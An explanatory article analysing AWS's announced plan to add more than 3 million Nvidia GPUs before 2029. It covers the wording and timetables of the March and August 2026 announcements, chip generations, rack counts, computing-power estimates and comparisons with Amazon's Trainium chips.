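# AWS's plan to add more than 3 million Nvidia GPUs before 2029

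## Background: AWS, its AI chips and how data centres are measured

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, operates data centres around the world and rents out the computers inside them. In two announcements in 2026, AWS said it would add more than 1 million graphics processing units (GPUs) from the chip designer Nvidia, starting that year, and 2 million more in 2027–2028. GPUs do most of the arithmetic behind current AI systems, and AWS intends to rent out the new ones as it does its other machines.

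### What AWS sells, and its place in Amazon

AWS customers pay to use computing, storage, databases and related software over the internet instead of buying the machines. Amazon's *Form 10-K* (2026), the company's annual report for 2025, lists start-ups, government agencies and academic institutions among these customers. The basic product is the instance, a computer of a chosen size that the customer controls remotely. A company that needs GPUs can rent an instance that contains them and run its own software on it, or it can use Bedrock, an AWS service that runs ready-made AI models, and pay for the output. Either way, the GPUs stay in a data centre that AWS runs, so the customer does not have to build one. DataCentreNews UK gives this as the attraction of getting Nvidia systems through the cloud.

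According to Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*, AWS earns most of its revenue as customers use its services, based on the quantity they use. It also sells some services, including computing, as a fixed quantity over a set term and books that revenue evenly across the term. Under both arrangements, AWS buys the hardware first and earns the money back over years.

AWS has no shares of its own. It is one of Amazon's three reporting segments, alongside North America and International, which are mostly retail. For the third quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) reported that AWS made up 23% of its sales ($46.0 billion of $201.9 billion) and 63% of its operating income ($17.8 billion of $28.1 billion). The quarterly releases give sales and operating income by segment but cash flow only for Amazon as a whole, so readers have to estimate what AWS alone spent in a quarter.

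### What the GPUs do

Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, which requires repeating one small calculation across millions of pixels. An ordinary processor, or CPU, has a modest number of versatile cores, while a GPU has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that all work at once. This design suits AI models because a model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and using the model means multiplying them by other numbers that represent the input. "AI accelerator" is the wider term for any chip built for this work, including Trainium, Amazon's own design. One GPU means one packaged chip, even if the package holds several pieces of silicon.

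Training creates a model. The GPUs run a batch of text or images through it, compare its predictions with the actual data, calculate how each parameter contributed to the error, and adjust all the parameters slightly to reduce it. They repeat this many times. Inference uses the finished model to answer requests. The parameters no longer change, and the GPUs produce an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The same GPU can do both jobs, so the number of GPUs doesn't show how much training or inference AWS expects to sell.

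AWS and Nvidia say they have worked together for 16 years, and Amazon credits them with the first cloud instance to contain GPUs. AWS already rents out older Nvidia GPUs, including the H100 and H200.

Those older chips are good enough to show why nobody runs a large model on one GPU. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 1,000 gigabytes, so it needs at least eight H200s before it has answered anything. That is inference. For training the limit is time. A common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic at six operations per parameter per token of training data. Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens: about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, and suppose it manages 40% of that in practice. One H100 would then need about 475 years. Ten thousand of them, at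 the same efficiency, would need about 17 days. (Both times are estimates, and they move in proportion to each of the inputs.)

Using many GPUs efficiently is hard because they have to combine their corrections after each training step before any of them can go on. A slow connection leaves thousands of expensive chips waiting, so the wiring matters almost as much as the chips. In the older arrangement, fast links connect the eight GPUs in a server, and a slower network connects the servers. A rack-scale system extends the fast links to a whole cabinet, commonly of 72 GPUs, which then works as one machine. The cabinet also contains CPUs, network switches and cooling equipment. If all of the 2 million GPUs for 2027–2028 came in cabinets of 72, AWS would have to install about 27,800 cabinets. The cabinet size is the least certain part of this estimate.

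### Terms for power and money

The six terms in the table recur in discussions of build-outs like this one. The company figures come from Amazon, and the other examples use invented round numbers.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | The electricity that computing equipment alone draws, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW; 1 GW is 1,000 MW) | 1,000 servers at 10 kilowatts each: 10 MW |
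| PUE (power usage effectiveness) | A site's total electricity divided by what its computing equipment uses | A site that draws 12 MW to run 10 MW of equipment: 1.2 |
| Cash capex | Cash spent in a period on buildings, equipment and other long-lived assets | Amazon in 2025: $128.3 billion |
| Run rate | The latest quarter's revenue multiplied by four | AWS, third quarter of 2026: $46.0 billion × 4 = $184 billion |
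| Backlog | Revenue that customers have contracted for and AWS has not yet delivered | A $300 million contract after AWS has delivered $100 million of service: $200 million |
| Free cash flow | Cash from operations minus purchases of property and equipment | Amazon, year to September 2026: $168.3 billion − $210.7 billion = −$42.4 billion |

Most of these measures are easy to misread. A gigawatt is a rate of energy use, so calculating total energy also requires a length of time. For example, equipment that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours. A figure in gigawatts may also refer to either IT power or the whole site's power. At a PUE of 1.2, the whole site draws 20% more than the IT equipment.

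Run rate flatters a business that is growing fast. AWS's run rate after the third quarter of 2026 was $184 billion, but its sales over the preceding four quarters, which one can add up from Amazon's releases, came to about $161 billion. The $184 billion becomes a year's revenue only if AWS holds the latest quarter's level for a year. (It may well do better than that. The point is that it had not yet earned the money.)

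AWS's backlog is the money customers have committed to pay for computing that AWS has agreed to supply but has not yet delivered. It stood at $496 billion at the end of June 2026 (Fortune, 2026) and $578 billion a quarter later, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese report on Amazon's October earnings call. AWS can book this revenue only as it supplies the computing, so late chips or buildings would delay it.

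Free cash flow can fall while profit rises, as is now happening at Amazon. Suppose AWS buys a server for $300,000 and expects it to last five years, which is within the range Amazon uses in its accounts. Free cash flow falls by the full $300,000 when Amazon pays, but operating income falls by $60,000 a year for five years. A company that keeps raising its purchases will therefore report healthy profits while its free cash flow shrinks. Both figures are accurate, but whether the purchases were wise depends on later revenue.

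### Chips, gigawatts and dollars

Companies state the size of an AI build-out in chips, power or dollars, and Amazon has used all three. Its plan for Nvidia GPUs is in chips, and its spending plan for 2026 is $220 billion. In October 2025, Outlook Business' *Amazon Beats Street View in Q3 Earnings* (2025) quoted Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, on adding "more than 3.8 gigawatts in the past 12 months". Converting between these units requires assumptions that Amazon has mostly not supplied.

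Converting a number of GPUs into gigawatts requires the power per GPU, including its share of the CPUs, switches and other equipment around it. This figure differs between generations of chip. For illustration, 1 million GPUs at 1.5 or 2 kilowatts each would need 1.5 or 2 GW of IT power. At a PUE of 1.2, the sites as a whole would draw 1.8 or 2.4 GW. Reasonable assumptions can therefore give four answers for the same number of chips, the largest 60% above the smallest.

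Estimating the number of chips from gigawatts is even less reliable, because AWS's data centres contain many kinds of equipment. Jassy introduced the 3.8 GW figure with a remark about demand for both "AI and core infrastructure", which includes ordinary servers as well as accelerators. Some of AWS's largest power commitments are for other chips. In its second-quarter results, Amazon (2026) described "multi-gigawatt" commitments by the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI to use Trainium. Dividing AWS's total gigawatts by the power of an Nvidia GPU would therefore greatly overstate how many Nvidia GPUs it has.

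Spending figures have the same problem, and they also cover businesses other than AWS and items other than chips. The $220 billion is for Amazon as a whole and includes robots, semiconductors and satellites, as D'Innocenzio (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. The annual report likewise describes the $128.3 billion of 2025 as mainly technology infrastructure, most of it for AWS, together with capacity for the warehouse and delivery network. The AWS part pays for land, buildings and electrical equipment as well as chips.

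Cash capex can also lag behind deliveries, because it records equipment only when Amazon pays for it. Over the year to June 2026, the value of property and equipment that Amazon had acquired but not yet paid for rose by $29.3 billion, according to the cash-flow statement in its second-quarter release. Some of what Amazon had received by then will count towards capex in a later quarter.

Leasing is the other complication, because cash capex excludes assets held under operating leases, a form of long-term rental. Amazon took on $24.9 billion of these assets in the same twelve months. Two companies could run identical data centres and report quite different capex because one rents the buildings.

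The three units also don't measure computing power. In a count of chips, an H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory counts the same as an H200 with 141. A gigawatt of newer chips generally does more work than a gigawatt of older ones, and dollar figures depend on what Nvidia charges. For most purposes, it is best to keep each figure in the unit the company used and to state the assumptions next to any conversion.

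### Who speaks for the plan

Five executives make most of the public statements about the plan, three at Amazon and two at Nvidia. Jassy has been Amazon's chief executive since July 2021. Before that he worked at AWS, as senior vice president from 2006 and chief executive from 2016, so he largely built the business he is now funding. Matt Garman has been chief executive of AWS since June 2024. He earlier spent almost six years as the vice president in charge of EC2, the AWS service that rents out instances. Matt Wood is AWS's chief AI and technology officer, according to *AI is expanding ambition, says AWS tech chief* (Mzekandaba, 2026), a report on his closing speech at the company's annual conference in December 2026.

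Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and chief executive, and Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, speak for the company. Huang said in the announcement of the 2 million GPUs that demand "is running ahead of every forecast", but he has a commercial interest in that claim because Nvidia sells the GPUs. Garman and Wood have a similar interest because they have the resulting capacity to rent out.

Some of these statements can be checked quickly. Jassy's $184 billion run rate is one quarter's reported sales multiplied by four, and a false sales figure in a results release would expose Amazon to legal action. In the same release he projected that AWS would grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which can't be checked yet. American securities law treats such projections as forward-looking statements and gives companies some protection if they turn out wrong. Amazon warns in its annual report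 that actual results "could differ materially" from them. A plan to install 2 million GPUs in 2027–2028 is also a forward-looking statement.

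## Establishing what AWS has promised

AWS plans to add Nvidia GPUs in two parts that together come to more than 3 million. Reporters calculated that total, which appears in neither announcement. Their sum is correct, but the companies have published few terms and give different dates for the larger part.

### Where the 3 million comes from

AWS made the first announcement on 16 March 2026 at GTC, Nvidia's developer conference (AWS News, *AWS and NVIDIA deepen strategic collaboration to accelerate AI*, 2026). In a blog post that day, AWS (2026) wrote that it "will add more than 1 million NVIDIA GPUs" across its cloud regions, starting in 2026. The post doesn't include an end date or a price.

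Ian Buck, a vice president at Nvidia, gave the end date three days later. He told Reuters that the sales would start in 2026 and extend through 2027, as Nellis (2026) reported in *Nvidia to sell 1 million chips to Amazon by end of 2027*. The deal also includes Nvidia's networking chips and its Groq inference chips, which Buck said came on top of the million GPUs.

The second announcement followed on 26 August, the day Nvidia reported its quarterly results. AWS, according to Amazon, "now plans to deploy an additional 2 million NVIDIA GPUs in 2027–2028". The reason Amazon gave was that demand had exceeded the expectations behind the March plan. Adding the two gives:

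more than 1 million (from 2026) + 2 million (2027–2028) = more than 3 million

The press added up the orders almost at once. On 27 August the total appeared in the headline of TweakTown's *Amazon triples its NVIDIA AI GPU order to 3 million chips* (2026) and in a report by the Chinese news agency 财联社, *亚马逊将加购200万块英伟达GPU 黄仁勋称需求超所有预测* (2026). The best-known version came 25 days later in TechRadar, when Amir (2026) wrote in *1.58-million-staff Amazon will soon have more Nvidia GPUs than employees* that AWS would buy "more than 3 million additional chips before 2029". The total and end date are the same, so nothing in the headline suggests a third order in September.

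The sum depends on what the 2 million GPUs are "additional" to. Kress, the finance chief, also used the word when she described the plan to analysts on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), but her sentence began with AWS's "already vast installed base" of Nvidia equipment. She could therefore have meant 2 million on top of whatever AWS had running in August. In that case, the 2 million might include the part of March's million that Nvidia had yet to deliver. If deliveries ran evenly from mid-March 2026 to the end of 2027, AWS would have had about a quarter of that million by late August, for an estimated total of about 2.25 million.

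The 2 million GPUs are probably in addition to those in the March plan, because Amazon first mentions that plan, then says demand has outgrown it, and then announces an additional 2 million. However, neither company's announcement gives a figure of 3 million, which would have settled the question.

News reports also differ on whether the figures are minimums. AWS's own wording supports that reading, since it said "more than 1 million" in March. But Capacity's *Nvidia inks deal to supply 1 million chips to AWS by 2027* (2026) has "around one million", and the headline of BTW Media's *Nvidia to supply up to one million AI chips to Amazon* turns the figure into a maximum. 财联社 likewise wrote of up to 3 million in total. The difference would affect any later check of the plan, because 2.5 million GPUs installed by the end of 2028 would fit "up to 3 million" but fall at least half a million short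 of "more than 3 million".

### What the words commit AWS to

News outlets variously report that AWS will deploy, buy or order the GPUs, or has committed to them. These are different events. AWS could order GPUs on terms that let it cancel or postpone, buy GPUs and store them until a building has power, or deploy GPUs that it leases from someone else. Deployment matters most to AWS's customers, who can rent only GPUs that are running, while purchases matter most to shareholders.

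Headlines tend to use the language of purchase where their articles use the language of planning. TechRadar's *AWS is preparing to unleash 2 million more Nvidia GPUs* and Fierce Network's *AWS massively upsizes its Nvidia GPU order*, both on the August announcement, are examples. Amazon's own page does the same to a lesser degree.

| Source | At the top | In the text |
|---|---|---|
| TechRadar, 30 August | "is buying" | "plans to add" |
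| Fierce Network | "order" | "expects to deploy" |
| Amazon, 26 August | "will deploy" | "plans to deploy" |

The companies seem to use "will" and "plans to" interchangeably, so the difference means little. AWS wrote in March that it "will add" the first million GPUs, and in August Amazon described the same statement as "plans to add". Virtualization Review's *Nvidia, AWS and Google Cloud Spotlight AI Infrastructure Push at GTC 2026* (2026) had already softened it to "plans to deploy" in March.

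The evidence that AWS has actually bought GPUs is stronger for March than for August. Buck, speaking for Nvidia, called the March transaction a sale, and Nellis reported that AWS had reached a deal to buy the GPUs. For August, the talk of buying comes mostly from the press. ServerNews' Russian report *Amazon купит ещё 2 млн чипов NVIDIA* ("Amazon will buy another 2 million NVIDIA chips", 2026) relies on a Bloomberg story with a similar title.

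Kress said that Nvidia had received purchase orders for Vera Rubin, its newest system, from every major hyperscaler (the industry's name for the largest cloud companies). AWS is one of those, so it has very probably ordered some of the GPUs it plans to install in 2027 and 2028. She didn't say how large the orders were, so AWS's could cover 5% of the 2 million GPUs or all of them.

On the same call she also said that OpenAI "has committed" to large deployments of Nvidia equipment through 2030, and she put its existing and planned commitments at about 12 gigawatts. She said only that AWS "is deploying" the GPUs. The different wording is weak evidence of a difference in commitment, because people on earnings calls don't choose every verb carefully. Amazon's own usage makes the distinction less clear, since its page calls the August measures "new commitments" in a passage about products already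 on sale. TechRadar was therefore not far from that usage when it called the March plan a "commitment" and a "pledge".

These statements don't disclose the terms that a legal commitment would have. Nellis reported that the two companies did not disclose the financial terms of the March deal. Capacity referred to a "contract" without giving its provisions, and BTW Media listed contract value among the things still to watch for. The August announcement gives no price, minimum quantity or penalty, and Kress mentioned none when she described the plan. The coverage doesn't report what AWS agreed to pay. The closest figure is a general market expectation from the news agency 财联社 that each GPU would cost at least tens of thousands of dollars before discounts for large customers.

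On the same call, Kress described a firmer arrangement, in which Nvidia gives some smaller cloud companies a "take-or-pay" commitment on part of a data centre's capacity. Nvidia pays for that part whether or not it uses it. A lender can rely on such a promise because breaking it has a known cost. Nobody outside AWS and Nvidia can say whether taking 2 million GPUs instead of 3 million would cost AWS anything, or how much. The next place to look is the companies' quarterly filings, where American companies report large purchase obligations, though usually as one total for many suppliers.

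Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, spoke for the company in the August announcement. He had resigned by mid-November, when Nvidia held its first earnings call without him, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*. One of the two people who put their names to the announcement therefore no longer runs the company that has to supply the GPUs, although his departure does not by itself cancel the plan.

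On this evidence, the 1 million GPUs announced in March are best treated as a sale with secret terms. The 2 million announced in August are a joint plan, probably backed by some orders.

### Two timetables for the 2 million

Amazon gave 2027–2028 as the dates for the 2 million GPUs. On the same day, Kress gave analysts different dates, "starting this quarter through the second quarter of fiscal 2029". A second transcript, Statementdog's *輝達 (NVDA) 2027 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, has the same quarter, so an error by one transcriber is unlikely.

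Her dates need converting because Nvidia's financial year runs about eleven months ahead of the calendar. Its second quarter of fiscal 2027 ended on 26 July 2026, according to Nvidia (2026). "This quarter" therefore began on 27 July 2026, and the second quarter of fiscal 2029 ends about two years later, in late July 2028. (Fiscal 2029 as a whole ends in January 2029. Anyone who remembers her phrase as "the second half of fiscal 2029" will put the end of the plan up to six months too late.)

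| | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (Kress) | Late July 2026 | Late July 2028 | 8 quarters |
| Amazon | January 2027 | December 2028 | 8 quarters |

Both periods last two years, but Nvidia's starts and ends about five months before Amazon's. The gap would make sense if Kress was giving the dates when Nvidia ships the GPUs and Amazon the dates when AWS has them running. After a GPU leaves the factory, it has to be delivered to a data centre, and AWS has to connect it to power, cooling and the network and test it. Five months is a plausible time for this, though rather long if the building is ready.

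Another of Kress's remarks on the call supports this explanation. She said Nvidia was already shipping Vera, its new CPU, to some customers "and starting this quarter, AWS". She had also said "starting this quarter" about the 2 million GPUs, and the Vera CPUs are part of the same plan. As chief financial officer, she has good reason to think in terms of shipments, since they bring in Nvidia's revenue.

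Kress's use of "deploying" rather than "shipping" counts against the shipping explanation. Neither company has explained the difference. Amazon may instead have rounded to calendar years because "2027–2028" is easier to read than a pair of Nvidia's fiscal quarters. The shipping explanation is still the most likely, but it is an inference.

The choice changes how many GPUs to expect each year. The estimates below treat the March figure as exactly 1 million GPUs, split equally between 2026 and 2027, and spread the 2 million evenly over each company's dates.

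| Calendar year | With Amazon's dates | With Nvidia's dates |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.5 million | 0.9 million |
| 2027 | 1.5 million | 1.5 million |
| 2028 | 1.0 million | 0.6 million |
| Total | 3.0 million | 3.0 million |

In both columns, 2027 has the most GPUs, about half of the total, because the two plans overlap that year. The split between 2026 and 2028 is much less certain. Deliveries are unlikely to be even, and the early ones are probably smaller. Kress expected Vera Rubin to make up only about 20% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter that had just begun. She expected growth in sales to the hyperscalers to pick up again only in the following quarter and in fiscal 2028, as the supply of Vera Rubin increased. That would move GPUs from the 2026 row into the later ones.

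On Nvidia's side, the main threat to either timetable is a shortage of components. Kress said customers had forecast purchases that would double Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2028, but the company expected revenue to grow by only about 70% because it could not get enough components. She expected supply to remain a bottleneck at least until that fiscal year ends in January 2028. That period includes six of the eight quarters in which AWS is supposed to receive its 2 million GPUs.

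The end of the schedule also leaves little room for delay. If Nvidia ships the last GPUs in July 2028 and AWS needs five months to install them, they enter service in the final weeks of the year. If deliveries are spread evenly over the eight quarters, each quarter accounts for 250,000 GPUs, so shipping the final batch one quarter late would push about that many into 2029.

The March plan has a similar gap. Buck's "through 2027" referred to sales, and AWS hasn't said when the first million will be running. With the same five-month lag, the last of them would enter service around May 2028, still before 2029.

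### The 100,000 GPUs for the US government

The August announcement includes a smaller plan for the US government. AWS and Nvidia intend to build "AI factories", Nvidia's term for data centres designed for AI work, with 100,000 GPUs on AWS's secure infrastructure. They would handle federal and national-security work at Impact Level 6 and above. The US Defense Department uses Impact Levels to rate how sensitive the data in a cloud service may be, and level 6 covers information classified up to Secret.

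Amazon does not say outright whether these 100,000 GPUs are part of the 2 million. The main plan covers AWS's global infrastructure "including AI factories", which suggests that they are. But Amazon describes the government factories in a separate paragraph that gives no dates, and the phrase could refer to factories for other customers. 财联社 counted the 100,000 in the 3 million total. Fierce Network described them as part of the expanded deal, which fits either reading.

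Whether the 100,000 GPUs are extra or part of the 2 million makes little difference to the totals. If they are extra, the August plan rises by 5%, from 2 million GPUs to 2.1 million, and the overall total rises from 3.0 million to 3.1 million. It is safer to count them within the 2 million, because counting them separately could add GPUs that AWS never promised. They matter more because they are meant for classified facilities, where the public will find it hard to confirm that they have arrived.

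### Misreadings of the count

The 3 million total combines the 1 million GPUs announced in March with the 2 million announced in August. Most of the August headlines used the 2 million figure, which is easy to mistake for the whole plan. Both announcements are about additions to what Kress called a vast installed base, so AWS will own more than 3 million Nvidia GPUs in total. Amir's headline lists the existing H100s and H200s separately.

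The same headline says Amazon will "soon" have more Nvidia GPUs than its 1.58 million employees. If the new GPUs arrive at an even rate, as assumed above, they alone would pass that number in about September 2027 using Amazon's dates, or June 2027 using Nvidia's. Counting the GPUs AWS already has would make the date earlier by an unknown amount.

Amazon's first-quarter results include a figure that could be confused with the 2 million. According to BTW Media, Amazon reported in April that it had "landed" more than 2.1 million AI chips, separate from the Nvidia deployment. That report came four months before the August announcement, so it can't be a progress report on the 2 million.

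The 3 million figure refers to individual GPUs, not "GPU servers". At eight GPUs per server, 3 million servers would contain 24 million GPUs. The period from the March announcement to the end of 2028 is less than three years, not five, and the "five months" on TweakTown's page is the time between the two announcements.

Finally, the GPU count does not come from Matt Wood, AWS's AI chief, who gives no number of GPUs in his interview with the trade magazine CRN, *AWS’ $220B AI Plan Is Driving A Sales Flywheel Effect* (Haranas, 2026). The interview appeared on 28 September, a week after Amir's headline. In it, Wood defends Amazon's $220 billion of capital spending, and the only chip he names is Graviton, Amazon's own CPU. He also describes the investment as building infrastructure "through 2026", whereas AWS plans to install most of the 3 million GPUs after that. Neither Wood nor the announcements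 give $220 billion as the price of 3 million GPUs, though a reader who combines the two stories could easily conclude that it is.

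## Identifying the chips, and why AWS buys them while making its own

When Amazon announced the 2 million GPUs in August 2026, it didn't say which models AWS would install. Given the dates, the main candidates are Blackwell Ultra, Rubin and Rubin Ultra, Nvidia's data-centre generations for 2026 to 2028. Their speeds differ several-fold, so the mix affects the plan's total computing power more than whether the final count is 2.5 million or 3 million. Amazon says its own accelerator, Trainium, does more work per dollar than GPUs. If so, it isn't obvious why AWS wants so many Nvidia GPUs.

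### Three generations of GPU

AWS was already renting out Blackwell Ultra in December 2025, when Nvidia listed the systems available on AWS. Garman launched the first Rubin machines on 1 December 2026 at re:Invent, AWS's annual conference (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*). Almost all the GPUs AWS switched on in 2026 must therefore be Blackwell Ultra or older. Nvidia plans to release Rubin Ultra in the second half of 2027, according to Heise's *Kyber Rack*, a report from Nvidia's March 2026 conference.

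The pieces of silicon in a GPU's package are called dies. Chip factories can't print a die much larger than 800 square millimetres, so Nvidia places two or more side by side and makes them work as one processor.

A chip's speed depends on precision, the number of bits it uses for each number. With 4 bits (FP4) instead of 8 (FP8) or 16, a chip does more operations per second and a model takes up less memory, but each number is less exact. The speeds below are for one package, in petaflops (10¹⁵ operations per second).

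| | Blackwell Ultra | Rubin | Rubin Ultra, as announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies per package | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Memory | 288 GB | 288 GB | about 1,000 GB |
| Speed at FP4 | about 15 | 50 | 100 |
| Speed at FP8 | about 5 | 17.5 | about 35 |
| Speed at 16 bits | about 2.5 | 4 | about 8 |
| GPUs per rack | 72 | 72 | 144 |
| Availability | On AWS by December 2025 | On AWS since 1 December 2026 | Planned for late 2027 |

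The Rubin speeds come from dividing the totals that Nvidia publishes for a site with 40,000 of them. At FP4, for instance, the site's 2 million petaflops work out at 50 per GPU. (That is the rating for inference. For training at FP4, the same division gives 35.)

Some of the other figures are estimates. In 2025, Data Center Dynamics reported Nvidia's claim that a rack of Rubin Ultras would reach 15,000 petaflops at FP4, 14 times the speed of a Blackwell Ultra rack. Dividing 15,000 by 14, and then by the 72 GPUs in a Blackwell Ultra rack, gives about 15 petaflops per GPU. The FP8 figure for the same chip follows from Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator*, which lists Amazon's chip at 2.5 petaflops and Nvidia's at nearly twice that. The 16-bit figure is based on the assumption that speed halves when the number of bits doubles.

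The Rubin Ultra column may already be out of date. Nvidia has dropped the four-die version because of packaging problems (Schilling, 2026, *Probleme beim Packaging*). The research firm SemiAnalysis expects Kyber, the new rack for Rubin Ultra, to slip to 2028 because of trouble with a large circuit board at its centre (James, 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*). Nvidia denied the delay and said its product plans hadn't changed (Li, 2026, *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*).

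The dispute makes only a limited difference to AWS, because most of the 2 million GPUs will probably be Rubin even on Nvidia's own schedule. A Rubin Ultra that shipped in late 2027 would probably not be running in an AWS data centre until 2028, and Nvidia expects to finish supplying the GPUs by July of that year.

### What counts as one GPU

In March 2025, Nvidia began to count each die as a GPU when naming its racks. It called the planned Rubin rack "NVL144", although the rack held 72 packages, the same number as the Blackwell rack, "NVL72". It called the Rubin Ultra rack, which had 144 packages of four dies each, "NVL576".

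The change misled people straight away. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server* (2025) contrasted the NVL72 systems then on sale with "a far larger NVL144 platform", although the number of packages had not doubled along with the number in the name.

Nvidia has since gone back to counting packages and sells the Rubin rack as NVL72, but it has also reused the old names for different machines. By March 2026, "NVL576" meant a system spread over several racks, as SemiAnalysis (2026) reported, and "NVL144" meant a Kyber rack with 144 packages. In an article, "NVL144" may therefore refer to a rack with 72 packages or one with 144, depending on when the article was published.

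AWS's figures almost certainly refer to packages, because both announcements came after Nvidia had returned to counting GPUs by package. If they referred to dies, 3 million GPUs would be only 1.5 million packages.

The phrase "NVIDIA GPUs" could also cover smaller products. In December 2025, Nvidia expected AWS to offer the RTX PRO 6000, a GPU for visual applications, within weeks. Amazon's August announcement doesn't restrict the 2 million to the large chips in the table. AWS has given no breakdown, so every estimate of the plan's computing power has to assume that few of the GPUs are smaller ones.

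### Racks and total computing power

At 72 GPUs to a rack, the whole plan needs about 41,700 racks:

3,000,000 ÷ 72 ≈ 41,700

If 1 million of the GPUs were Rubin Ultras in Kyber racks of 144, the total would fall to about 34,700 racks. Dividing all 3 million GPUs by 144 because an article mentions "NVL144" would give about 20,800 racks, half the correct number for Rubin.

Some of the GPUs won't go into these racks. Besides the rack-scale system, which AWS calls an UltraServer, Garman launched the P7-Rubin instance. AWS probably builds it from ordinary servers with fewer GPUs, so the number of cabinets could exceed 41,700. Power use per rack also varies widely. Huang put the figure for a Kyber rack at 600 kilowatts.

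Analysts often convert computing power into H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia's older H100 GPUs that would match it. An H100 does about 1 petaflop at 16 bits and about 2 at FP8, so a Rubin equals 4 H100s at 16 bits and 8.75 at FP8. The H100 can't calculate in FP4, so analysts usually compare a new chip's FP4 speed with the H100's FP8 speed, which makes a Rubin equal to 25 H100s.

The table applies these ratings to two possible mixes. The first has 1 million Blackwell Ultras, 2 million Rubins and no Rubin Ultras. The second has 0.5 million Blackwell Ultras, 1.5 million Rubins and 1 million Rubin Ultras, roughly one generation for each year from 2026 to 2028. Because Nvidia has reportedly dropped the four-die Rubin Ultra, the last column repeats the second mix with a two-die version that is no faster than Rubin. The totals are estimates, in millions of H100 equivalents.

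| Precision | No Rubin Ultra | 1 million Rubin Ultras, four dies | 1 million Rubin Ultras, two dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 10.5 | 15.3 | 11.3 |
| FP8 | 20.0 | 31.9 | 23.1 |
| FP4 (H100 at FP8) | 57.5 | 91.3 | 66.3 |

At FP8, for example, the first mix comes to 1 million × 2.5 + 2 million × 8.75 = 20 million.

The same 3 million GPUs can therefore be equivalent to anywhere from 10 million to 91 million H100s. Precision accounts for more of that range than the mix of chips does, and writers who want a large number have an incentive to choose FP4. Of the figures in the table, 20 million is the most reasonable for the plan, since all the chips can run at FP8 and few Rubin Ultras are likely to arrive in time.

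This estimate is probably still too high. Garman said the Vera Rubin UltraServer, which combines Rubin GPUs with Nvidia's Vera CPUs, has two and a half times the inference performance and nearly twice the training performance of its Blackwell Ultra predecessor. The FP8 ratings imply three and a half times. Using Garman's ratios instead, and assuming that both machines have 72 GPUs, lowers the first mix to between 12.5 million and 15 million H100 equivalents.

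For inference, even a measured ratio applies only to the job measured. A summary on the forum SemiWiki of tests by SemiAnalysis gives Blackwell racks up to about 100 times the throughput of H100s when the system has to answer each user very quickly, far more than any rating in the table suggests. Much of the difference comes from memory and the links between chips, so the research group Epoch AI has started to include both when it compares chips for inference, as Li (2026) explained in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*.

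### Trainium

Amazon's chip designer, Annapurna Labs, has three recent generations of Trainium in production or development.

Trainium2 came in groups of 16 or 64 linked chips, according to SemiAnalysis. Its successor, Trainium3, began shipping at the start of 2026. Each chip has 144 gigabytes of memory, and AWS puts up to 144 of them in one system. Tom's Hardware lists that system at 360 petaflops at FP8, the same as an Nvidia rack with half as many chips (72 Blackwell Ultras).

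AWS expects Trainium4 in the second half of 2027. It had aimed for six times the computing speed of Trainium3 and four times the memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads its memory. 凤凰网's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026) reported that AWS raised those figures to ten and five at re:Invent. AWS credits part of the improvement to AI agents, which ran hundreds of experiments on power use in parallel. They finished months of work in under a week and made one important circuit 30% more efficient.

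The tenfold figure applies only to FP4. Memory capacity only doubles, to 288 gigabytes, the same as a Rubin's. Trainium4 will reach an estimated 25 petaflops at FP4, half of Rubin's rating, but only if Trainium3 is no faster at FP4 than at FP8. AWS can make up some of the difference by joining more chips, since up to 1,152 Trainium4s will work as one system.

Amazon's often-repeated claim of "30–40%" better price-performance compares Trainium3 with Trainium2, not with GPUs. Trainium2 had "about 30% better price-performance than comparable GPUs", according to Amazon's summary of Jassy's latest letter to shareholders. Multiplying the two gives Trainium3 an advantage of roughly 70–80% over the GPUs that competed with Trainium2. Nvidia has since released newer GPUs, so that figure doesn't apply to the ones AWS is now buying.

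Demand for Trainium looks real, though most of the evidence comes from Amazon. Jassy described Trainium2 as largely sold out and Trainium3 as nearly fully subscribed, and customers had already reserved a significant part of Trainium4. AWS's Bedrock service runs most of its inference on Trainium. Customers including Anthropic and OpenAI have reportedly committed to spending $225 billion on Trainium.

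Chen (2026) reported in *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate* that Amazon's chip sales passed an annual run rate of $25 billion in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, AWS would need nine years to earn the $225 billion in commitments, and the run rate includes Graviton and other chips besides Trainium. The commitments therefore depend on AWS installing Trainium much faster than it has so far.

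### What an outside test found

The best outside evidence on Trainium3 is *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026), published in the last week of November. It reports results from AgentX, a SemiAnalysis benchmark that replays recorded sessions of people using an AI coding agent and measures how well a system handles them. Trainium3 delivered more performance per dollar of total ownership cost than every other accelerator except Vera Rubin.

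EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) reports that Trainium3 was 4% faster than GB300, the rack-scale version of Blackwell Ultra. Trainium3's total cost was $1.05 per chip-hour, against $2.31 for Nvidia's chip. In the configuration tested, it delivered up to 2.28 times GB300's performance per dollar.

Nearly all of that advantage comes from cost:

$2.31 ÷ $1.05 = 2.20, and 2.20 × 1.04 ≈ 2.29

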